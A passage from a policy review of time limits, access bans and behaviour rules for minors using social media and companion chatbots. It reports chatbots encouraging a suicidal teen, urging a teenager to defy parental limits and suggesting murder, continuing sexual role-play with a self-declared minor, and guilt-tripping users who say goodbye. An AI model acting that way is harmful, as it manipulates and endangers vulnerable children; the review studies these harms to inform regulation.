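eSafety's survey gives some reason to expect the opposite. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. Three-quarters of children still thought most of their peers were online, though, so this change has a long way to go before it could keep many teenagers away. eSafety's later surveys, which will continue until late 2027, should show which forecast is right.

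Trials that assign individual teenagers to a one-hour limit also can't fully show the effect of a law, because teenagers whose friends carry on as usual may lose more contact than they would if the limit covered everybody. A trial that assigned whole schools or year groups would give a much closer estimate.

### Strictness, enforcement and side effects

The three restrictions are hard to rank by their results. TikTok's prompt reduced viewing time by 1.4% in an experiment. In surveys without a comparison group, the share of children with accounts fell by a fifth after Australia's ban, and the share using the platforms fell by a twentieth. Virginia's limit has no results. The figures are consistent with stricter rules having larger effects, but they measure different things.

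The Australian platforms give a better comparison because they all faced the same law:

| Platform | Children with an account before | Three months after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% | 30% |
| TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% | 23% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% | 19% |
| Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% | 11% |
| Facebook | 12.4% | 11.2% | 10% |

The declines on Instagram and Facebook, which Meta owns, were small enough to be due to chance. Results may have differed between platforms because some companies removed accounts more thoroughly, or because children lose less with a YouTube account, since they can still watch most videos without one. Companies' efforts clearly mattered, since many children kept their accounts simply because no platform had checked their age. An access ban that a child can evade by entering a false birthdate is not much stricter than a prompt.

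Enforcing the law in court is slow because eSafety has to prove that a platform failed to take "reasonable steps". This requires evidence about which steps the company could have taken, how well they would have worked and what they would have cost. The regulator had hoped to decide by mid-2026 whether to act against Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok or YouTube, but it was still investigating them when it published its evaluation.

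Misjudging someone's age does more harm under stricter rules. An adult shown a prompt by mistake loses a few seconds. Under Virginia's law, a 17-year-old whom a platform took for 15 would need a parent's permission or proof of age to continue after an hour. In Australia, the same teenager would lose the account. The count of 4.7 million removals does not show how many of the accounts belonged to people aged 16 or over. The software in the government's trial wrongly refused roughly one in ten 16-year-olds, and platforms may do no better.

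Both laws also require age checks on people who are old enough. In Australia, between 13% and 27% of the under-16s surveyed by Barnes and colleagues had already uploaded a selfie, depending on the platform. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) argues that such checks should at least make forbidden access much harder, without disproportionate side effects. Australia's checks did not make access much harder in their early months, so families gave up some privacy for little protection. In a survey by Bursztyn and colleagues from that period, 75% of the banned teenagers called evasion easy.

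Children most feared that the ban would affect their contact with friends. Before it began, 44% expected a bad effect, but three months later only 20% reported one, while 12% reported a good effect. Some found it harder to communicate or felt less connected. Bursztyn and colleagues found that teenagers who stayed off the platforms were more bored and struggled to keep up with friends, but also felt less pressure to check their phones and had more quality time with family and friends.

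These drawbacks would probably change if platforms enforced the ban properly. More children would lose their accounts, but fewer would be the only one in their group without one. A teenager aged 13 to 15 told eSafety they felt less left out now that more of their friends were off social media. An age limit of 16 splits almost every class of 15- and 16-year-olds between those allowed an account and those not. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore discuss setting the limit by school year, so that classmates would regain access together.

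## Companion chatbots: what has been tried for minors

Companies and lawmakers began restricting minors' use of companion chatbots in earnest in 2025. They have tried time quotas, curfews and access bans like those for games and social media. Many of their rules also limit what a chatbot may write to a minor, which has no counterpart in the gaming limits. Character.AI went further than other companies by ending open-ended chat for under-18s, but there is very little evidence of what its young users did next.

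### How many minors use them

In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, 72% of teenagers had used a companion chatbot at least once, and more than half said they used one a few times a month, according to ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous*. These figures show that use is common but do not establish that it is compulsive, since the 72% includes anyone who tried a chatbot just once.

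Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in late 2025, of whom around 10%, or about 2 million, were under 18, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The true number of minors was probably higher, because the company relied on the ages users gave, so minors who claimed to be 18 counted as adults. In a lawsuit filed against the company in January, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) says that more than 180 million people visit its website each month, but this is almost certainly a count of visits. Jones reports 184 million visits in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*.

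*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, cites the company's co-founder Noam Shazeer, who put average use at about two hours a day. It also mentions reports of teenagers using the service for as long as seven hours a day.

### The cases that led to restrictions

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after confiding for months in a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. According to court documents, he told it about his suicidal thoughts and its replies encouraged him. His mother, Megan Garcia, was the first person to sue Character.AI. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle the case on undisclosed terms.

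Two families in Texas sued over harm to an 11-year-old and a 17-year-old. The 17-year-old, known as J.F., began to hurt himself and withdrew from his family over six months of using a companion chatbot app. When he complained that his parents limited his screen time, chatbots urged him to fight their rules, and one suggested that murder could be an acceptable response. Unlike the games in the earlier cases, a chatbot can try to persuade a child to resist the limit itself.

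The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who first used ChatGPT for homework and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that the chatbot replaced human company and encouraged him. Because ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, the case gave lawmakers a reason to look beyond apps sold as companions.

More than 40 state attorneys general then wrote to the leading AI developers about harmful conversations with children, and the Federal Trade Commission asked seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, how their chatbots affect young users. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a state bill, also cites reports that Meta's internal rules had let its chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

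### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that by 25 November it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. These conversations, in which the user can write anything and the character replies, were its main product. Until the ban took effect, minors had a daily time limit that started at two hours and was due to shrink over the following weeks (Fortune, 2025). If Shazeer's average also held for minors, the limit at first restricted only those who used the service more than most.

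Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told The New York Times that chatbots were not the right entertainment for teenagers and that there were better ways to serve them, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. The ban started in the United States, and Deniz Demir, the company's head of safety engineering, later told ABA Journal that the company was extending it to other countries.

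To apply the ban, Character.AI had to find the minors among its users. A September 2025 Georgetown Law study of its practices describes how platforms ask for an age at sign-up, which any child can lie about. The company therefore began to estimate ages from the type of character a user chose to chat with, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. This is a weak way to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. It would mistake a college student who enjoys high school stories for a minor, and might mistake a 14-year-old who prefers historical figures for an adult.

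The ban covers only free conversation with characters. Minors can still reread their old chats, generate images within safety limits, and use the app's games and storytelling features. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* describes two other features: Scenes, in which users step into a prepared storyline with a favourite character, and Streams, in which two characters interact with each other. A prepared storyline gives a lonely teenager much less opportunity to confide in a character than free conversation does, but it still gives them a reason to open the app every day.

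The announcement divided the company's critics. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, called it a big step and said that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen a company take responsibility this way. Garcia said the age checks meant little unless the company explained how they would work. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, said that the ban left the company's incentives unchanged and that adults were vulnerable to the same manipulation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

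### What followed the ban

There appears to be no independent study of whether the ban reduced minors' use of Character.AI, how many minors got around it, or how many moved to another chatbot. The available evidence is mostly anecdotal.

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* says that the company enforces age limits weakly, that signing up with a false age is easy and that young people still get in. Its main evidence is that many young people share their characters and conversations on TikTok. This is weak evidence about the ban, because the conversations may be old and a person who looks 17 may be 19.

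Jones reports that teenagers were unhappy to lose their chats. Not all of them opposed restrictions, however. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyses users' accounts of companion chatbots. Some users wanted stronger protection for minors but thought that a sudden, total restriction took away emotional support and a creative outlet. One recommended sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. Another stopped using a platform that put them in a restricted mode and asked for face verification, because they feared hackers or being identified. These accounts don't show how common each reaction was.

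That last user may have been an adult, and nobody has published a count of adults whom Character.AI wrongly blocked. The number could be large even if the software is fairly good, because most users are adults. Suppose, using invented error rates, that the software catches 80% of 2 million minors and wrongly flags 5% of 18 million adults. It then flags

2,000,000 × 0.8 = 1,600,000 minors and 18,000,000 × 0.05 = 900,000 adults.

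More than a third of the people it blocks would be adults, who would have to prove their age to get their chats back. Meanwhile, 400,000 minors would keep chatting as before.

*Companion chatbots* (2026), by the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, describes a market of several leading companies and thousands of knockoffs. A teenager who lost access to Character.AI could easily download another app or ask a general-purpose assistant to play the same character. The ban may therefore have moved some minors to services with weaker safeguards, but without figures this is a guess.

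The company banned open-ended chat for American minors in November 2025 but let minors in other countries keep it for longer, which would make a study possible. A researcher could use difference-in-differences to compare changes in the two groups' chatbot use, sleep or loneliness over those months. The company has usage records, and a survey could measure sleep and loneliness.

The company may not last long enough to supply them. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The ban probably contributed little, since minors were a small share of its users. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs.

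On 2 December the company announced that a newly formed buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that no accounts or data of under-18s will go to the buyer. But the company can hold back only the accounts it believes belong to minors, so if its software took a 15-year-old for an adult, the buyer will get that child's account and everything they told the chatbots.

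The buyer has promised to keep the company's safety standards. But no law required Character.AI to ban open-ended chat for minors in 2025, so a later owner could reverse the ban wherever the law still allows.

### California's break reminders

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The law excludes customer-service bots, most simple voice assistants, and video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, warns that the line between a companion and a purely functional chatbot will not always be clear.

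Some duties cover users of any age. An operator must have a published protocol to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human.

For a user the operator knows to be a minor, the law adds three duties:

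- The operator must disclose that the chatbot is an AI.
- It must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against the chatbot telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.
- By default, it must remind the minor at least every three hours during continuing interactions to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

The reminder is even weaker than TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which barely reduced teenagers' viewing. A minor who spends two hours a day on Character.AI, the average Shazeer gave, would never see it. One who chatted for seven hours without stopping would see it twice and could keep chatting each time.

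These extra duties also depend on what the operator knows about a user's age, which could give companies a reason not to ask. Another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, reduces this problem. It requires app developers to request a signal of the user's age range from the phone's operating system or the app store, and treats a developer that receives the signal as knowing the age, even if the developer ignores it. The signal will still be wrong if a child uses a parent's phone.

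Someone harmed by a breach of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. They do not have to report how long minors use their chatbots or whether anyone stops after a reminder, so these reports will not show whether the reminders work.

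### Parental controls in ChatGPT

OpenAI lets parents link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's and set quiet hours, during which the teenager cannot use the service. Like the blocked hours in South Korea's parental-choice system, quiet hours have no effect unless parents set them up. A teenager can also switch to a different chatbot when quiet hours begin.

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. It has stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). Bonifacic's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (2026) reports that OpenAI will try to enrol all young users automatically. The content protections therefore do not depend on parents, but they do depend on OpenAI guessing the user's age correctly.

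Linked parents may also get a warning if their child seems at risk of self-harm. OpenAI's software looks for signs of danger, and a small team of reviewers decides whether to alert the parent. The alert does not include the conversation. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group, tested this system in October 2026. Its researchers set up four accounts for 13-year-olds, in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent's account. From each child's account, they sent the same 30 questions about eating disorders, substance abuse, suicide and self-harm.

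The British and Irish parents received warnings within 15 minutes of the researchers' first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents had received none five days after the test. No alerts concerned eating disorders, although the researchers considered half of ChatGPT's initial replies on that topic harmful.

Across all topics, the researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. After they pressed further on the others, often by presenting the question as homework or fiction, the total rose to 98. OpenAI objected that the method is not applied consistently across AI products. The test shows that a parent who hears nothing cannot assume all is well. It does not show how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful answer, and four accounts are far too few to tell whether the country made a difference.

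A second group of testers, at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, reported that alerts came only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. In the British and Irish tests, however, alerts came on new accounts. Both groups found that some worrying conversations produced no alert.

### Time limits in California and China

California has since moved from reminders to time limits. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires chatbots to have safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents. Companies that fail to act could be liable. OpenAI supported the law.

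Under the version of the bill that a state senate committee considered in April 2026, limits on time and notifications would be default settings that only a parent could change, and parents could switch off access for a child under 16. The bill would also bar advertising targeted at children and overly sycophantic responses, meaning flattery and agreement that keep a user engaged. Operators would have to meet their first duties, such as a yearly assessment of risks to children, by 1 July 2027, and undergo independent audits later. Lawmakers may have changed some of these details before the bill passed.

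A federal court blocked Virginia's one-hour social media limit on First Amendment grounds. That limit was also a default that only parents could lift. A company could challenge California's limits on the same grounds.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The first draft would require a service to prompt any user to pause after two hours of continuous use. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship, and guardians would be able to limit a child's time, block particular characters and prevent payments. The American rules described here do not limit what minors spend on chatbots.

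### Access bans

American lawmakers have been reluctant to ban minors from chatbots. In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have kept children from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harm, such as encouraging self-harm or sexual interactions. Governor Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might unintentionally lead to a total ban, and argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely. His concern about a ban is reasonable because a company can hardly prove that a chatbot will never produce a harmful reply, and the safest way to comply would be to exclude everyone under 18. Microsoft made a similar choice when it restricted Minecraft to adults in South Korea.

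New York went further in 2026 with A10008C. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker by the consumer group Public Citizen, describes it as a ban on companion chatbots for minors on social media platforms. A chatbot inside a service like Instagram is an obvious target. Whether the ban reaches a separate companion app is less clear, because that depends on what counts as a social media platform, although Character.AI has had its own social feed since August 2025.

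The GUARD Act, a bill in the United States Senate, would ban companies from providing companion chatbots to minors. Senators from both parties introduced it in October 2025, the same week as Character.AI's announcement, but it had not reached the Senate floor by early 2026.

Public Citizen's tracker lists 11 state laws on minors and chatbots enacted between January and 23 June 2026, in ten states. Public Citizen classes seven as protecting minors only from "extreme harms". Georgia and Washington also restricted manipulative features, and Tennessee, which passed two laws, made it illegal to train a chatbot to be manipulative. Only New York's law was a ban. A Minnesota bill to keep minors off chatbots failed. Eleven of the 12 bills that would have let parents consent to manipulative features also failed, and sponsors withdrew the other. Giving parents the final say has been popular in social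 media laws, but so far not in laws on how chatbots behave.

The preference for narrow laws may partly reflect federal pressure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, and states that keep such laws could lose some federal funding. Brian McGinnis, a privacy lawyer, told ABA Journal that the order might push states towards narrower bills aimed at specific harms.

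| Rule | Limits on time | Limits on access | Limits on the chatbot's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's own rule, 2025 | Two hours a day at first, for less than a month | No open-ended chat for under-18s | None in this rule |
| ChatGPT's controls and teen version | Quiet hours, if a parent sets them | None | Stronger protections on self-harm and on romantic or sexual chats |
| California SB 243, in force January 2026 | A reminder every three hours, but no limit | None | Measures against suicide-related and sexual content |
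| California SB 1119, signed September 2026 | Time limits for minors | In the April version, parents could switch off access for under-16s | Safety plans and alerts to parents |
| New York A10008C, enacted 2026 | None | No companions for minors on social media platforms | None that the tracker mentions |
| GUARD Act, introduced October 2025 | None | No companions for minors | None needed if minors have no access |
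| China's draft rules, December 2025 | A prompt after two hours, and limits set by guardians | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | Guardians can block particular characters |

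## Would time limits suit companion chatbots?

A time limit can reduce only harms that grow with time spent. The main worry about games was that they took hours from children's sleep and schoolwork. A companion chatbot can also do harm with a single reply, so the value of a curfew or quota depends on which harm lawmakers want to prevent.

### Which harms depend on minutes of use

Dangerous or sexual replies can come early in a chat, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate found when it tested ChatGPT in October 2026. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describes a user whose chatbot carried on with sexual role-play after the user said they were underage. Halving a child's daily use would probably halve such replies at best. A filter that caught nine in ten would block far more, and would also protect a child who chats for only five minutes.

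Emotional dependence builds up through repeated contact, so time spent chatting could matter more. Lost sleep and less time with other people are the harms most directly tied to time, because chatting can take the place of both. A limit helps only if the child uses the freed time to sleep or see friends rather than watch videos.

### What the trials randomised

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes mixed evidence on companion chatbots. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness and dependence, some find that the chatbots relieve loneliness, and others find no measurable effect. Links that the researchers did not test by random assignment are correlations, and the cause could run either way.

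*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned whether people typed or spoke, and whether they discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked, but they did not assign how long people used it.

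Participants who chose to talk for longer ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. Longer use may have caused this, or people whose month was going badly may have talked to the chatbot more. The trial had no group without a chatbot. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged about 28, so the trial provides little evidence about a teenager who spends two hours a day on Character.AI.

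People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. A rule that covered only apps sold as companions could therefore miss part of the problem.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. This is good evidence that a companion does not hook everyone who tries it. But the researchers paid people to take part, and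 few may have been looking for a companion. A trial of this size could also miss a serious effect on a small minority.

The largest trial is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

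People with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and wanted future AI companionship more, both by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. At first they found these versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addictions, and they saw it in 23% of participants. They estimate that relationship-seeking behaviour produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. After four weeks, relationship-seeking behaviour had made no measurable difference to emotional or social health.

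Everyone in this trial had the same schedule, so the differences came from the chatbot's behaviour, not extra sessions. This is the strongest evidence that a rule on how chatbots behave could reduce attachment. No trial has tested whether a limit on minutes could do the same by assigning regular users to different amounts of time.

### Longer studies and evidence on young people

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at first tended to go on doing so. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The links are weak. For interaction intensity, the first has a standardised coefficient of −0.17 and the second about 0.14, and multiplying them gives

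−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

Someone whose chatbot use is one standard deviation above average would thus have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of lost company, a difference too small to notice in one person. The researchers measured chatbot use and company at the same time, so people may have turned to chatbots because they already had little company.

Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). They questioned people four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. People who felt less connected went on to use social chatbots more. More chatbot use also predicted more loneliness when loneliness was measured with a single question, but it did not predict lower scores on a broader measure of social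 connection. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory.

Averages may hide the people at greatest risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) summarises research in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companion chatbots had lower well-being. A limit would most need to help these users, who also have the fewest people to turn to when it takes effect.

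The evidence on minors consists of surveys and online posts. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. But about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without one used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users (7 ÷ 33 ≈ 21%), so most young companion users have not replaced all their friends with AI.

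*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* draws on 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model judged likely to come from teenagers, some of which described giving up sleep, schoolwork and time with people. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares teenagers' and parents' posts, found that attachment and dependence was the risk teenagers raised most often, in 19% of cases. Only a small share raised sexual or age-inappropriate conversations. These posts show that the harms occur, but not how common they are, because the researchers looked for posts about relationships with AI.

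Night use is especially poorly documented. *Chatbots Are in Our Kids’ Beds (Literally)*, a post on the parenting blog Screenagers, cites a 2026 study in which up to 22% of teenagers used AI apps between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. That could include a 17-year-old finishing homework at 10:15, and the figure does not measure lost sleep.

### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Games use rewards to bring players back, but a companion chatbot can also plead with a user who tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers counted replies that tried to keep the user from leaving, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting at a secret.

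| App | Share of goodbyes that met a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion does not have to behave this way. The other five averaged 37%.

The researchers then tested whether the replies keep people chatting by having 1,161 adults each chat for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Those who got a friendly farewell stayed for 16 more seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those whose chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say stayed for 98 more seconds and sent 3.6 messages, and curiosity helped explain why they stayed longer. Across the manipulative replies, anger helped explain the extra messages but not the extra time, and enjoyment explained neither. In a sample of people who wrote back after a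 manipulative reply, 75% said again that they wanted to leave.

An extra minute and a half is a small loss. The participants were adults who had just met the chatbot, so the effect on a 14-year-old who has talked to the same character for months could be larger or smaller. Some of the Reddit users described characters that acted upset when told the user would be away, and one user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school despite knowing the character was not real.

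### When a companion changes or disappears

Any strict limit takes something away from children who already use companions, and research on adults suggests that this can hurt. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users worldwide. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts in Replika's Reddit communities. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points, after barely changing over the same weeks a year earlier. Seven weeks after the order, the company let existing users return to the old version.

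In a separate survey, 120 Replika users rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn various losses. Losing their companion scored 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. The researchers recruited them from Replika's online communities, so they are probably more attached than most users.

People can also grow attached to a general assistant. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts, from only 381 accounts, protesting OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion. OpenAI restored the model within days. Lai also describes earlier research on the companion app Soulmate. After the app shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion on another service.

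One post, probably from a teenager, described a panic attack on waking to find the site down. Another user said an app had helped them manage their mental health until it shut them out for being a minor. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) recommends that companies announce such changes in advance, introduce them gradually and keep the old version available for a while. A daily quota that shrinks over a few months would follow this advice. Character.AI tried something similar but allowed less than a month. Time limits may therefore be more useful for easing users off a companion than as a permanent rule.

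### Curfews, quotas and reminders

A night curfew is meant to prevent lost sleep. A company that knows a user's age can easily comply by blocking the account after 11 p.m. A child can still give a false birthdate or use a parent's account, but one who has confided in the same character for months may not want to start again on an account without that history.

The larger problem is that children can switch to something else. South Korea's gaming curfew produced no measurable gain in sleep, and children there could turn to videos and phone games. A curfew on chatbots alone would also let children keep using their phones in bed. Screenagers recommends keeping devices out of bedrooms, which covers every app but depends on parents.

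A chatbot curfew also carries a risk that a gaming curfew did not, because a teenager in distress at 1 a.m. may have nobody else to talk to. The service could switch to a limited mode at night that ends role-play but still responds to signs of danger, gives a crisis line number and can alert a human. No trial has tested whether distressed teenagers would use such a mode or close the app.

**A daily quota** counts an hour of practising French the same as an hour with a character that begs the child to stay. If each service has its own quota, a child can also use several in turn. A quota might still protect the heaviest users. One parent quoted in *What Parents Can See* described three hours a night on Character.AI, and a one-hour quota there would free two hours if the child did not move to another service. The best evidence that this would help is a weak correlation between heavy use and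 less time with people.

**Break reminders** are unlikely to matter. TikTok's dismissible prompt cut teenagers' viewing by 1.4%, and California's chatbot reminder appears only every three hours. Reminding users that the chatbot is not human may do even less, since many of the Reddit users already knew this and still felt guilt or grief. The character may also be asking the user to stay when the company's reminder appears.

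### An access ban

An access ban would prevent all four kinds of harm (harmful replies, dependence, lost sleep and lost time with other people) if companies enforced it and minors could not find a companion chatbot elsewhere. It also has an advantage over a social media ban, because many teenagers stay on social media only as long as their friends do, whereas a companion is useful whether or not classmates have one. A child can therefore give it up without losing touch with them.

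The number of companies that must comply depends on what the ban covers. Kirk and colleagues found that 68% of participants who had sought companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a dedicated companion. If teenagers are similar, a ban on companion apps would require action against thousands of small companies and would still miss most of this use. Rules for a few large assistants would cover far more of it, but banning minors from those assistants would also take away help with homework.

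Downloadable models are harder to control because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already copied. The relationship-seeking chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues were built on one. A model of that size needs a much more powerful computer than a phone, so most children would use one through somebody else's website. A government could still act against popular sites, but small foreign ones may ignore it, as many game companies ignored Belgium's loot box ban.

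A chatbot company might estimate age from what users write. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* tested a language model on 1,000 posts. The model missed 26% of those labelled as teenage and wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the rest. At those rates, Character.AI would have missed about 520,000 of its roughly 2 million minors and wrongly flagged about 290,000 of its 18 million adults. Real results could be worse, because nobody verified the ages of the people who wrote the test posts.

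### Duties on how the chatbot behaves

Lawmakers could instead require chatbots to refuse sexual role-play with minors, handle talk of suicide safely and let users leave without pressure. Regulators could check much of this with far less work than it takes to check whether a game sells loot boxes. The audit by De Freitas and colleagues needed only 200 short chats per app, and a regulator could repeat it after each update.

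A rule against manipulating users into staying when they say goodbye could protect people of every age, since adults lose nothing of value when a chatbot can't do this. It would need no age check, so it would also protect a child using a parent's account. Adults may want sexual content, so a rule restricting it for minors still depends on knowing the user's age. But mistaking an adult for a minor would do less harm than under a ban, because the adult would lose one feature rather than the whole chatbot.

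Minors might leave a restrained chatbot for a more affectionate one. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some reason to expect that most would not, because people came to like the colder versions more over the month. But the relationship-seeking versions were much more appealing in the first session, which is when a new user compares apps.

In the trial, attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and fell when the chatbot became extremely eager. A rule that banned only extreme eagerness could therefore push companies towards the level that creates the most attachment, and typical models released in 2025 were already close to it. Extreme coldness also had a drawback. Among participants who chose to say goodbye, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

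### The case for limits and the case against

The case for limits is strongest for children who want to stop and cannot. A chatbot can argue with a user who tries to leave, and in one of the Texas lawsuits chatbots urged a 17-year-old to fight his parents' limits. If the company applies a cut-off outside the conversation, the chatbot cannot talk the child into staying. Limits are also easy to explain and audit, whereas regulators and companies may dispute for years what counts as fostering dependence. Caution may also be sensible while researchers have so little data on minors.

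ITIF, which opposes mandatory time limits, bans and break reminders, argues that children will evade limits with extra accounts or a parent's login. Many children in China and Australia have done so. But China's gaming limits probably still reduced minors' play, so evasion weakens a rule without making it useless.

ITIF also argues that time caps undermine parents, who know their own children and should have better controls instead. Better controls would suit families who see a problem. But a teenager's conversations with a chatbot are easy to hide, and the parents' accounts in *What Parents Can See* were less specific than the teenagers'. Parents who do not know about a problem will not set a limit. A default limit that parents can lift would address much of ITIF's objection, although a court has blocked Virginia's version for social media, and ITIF expects chatbot limits to face similar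 lawsuits.

The most serious objection to time limits is that they could reduce young people's access to support. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* points out that young people use companions for advice, social-skills practice and emotional help at any hour. It also cites a finding that one in eight adolescents asks chatbots for mental-health advice, and notes that much of rural America lacks mental-health professionals. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long study, found short-term relief, with participants feeling less lonely after a session than before it.

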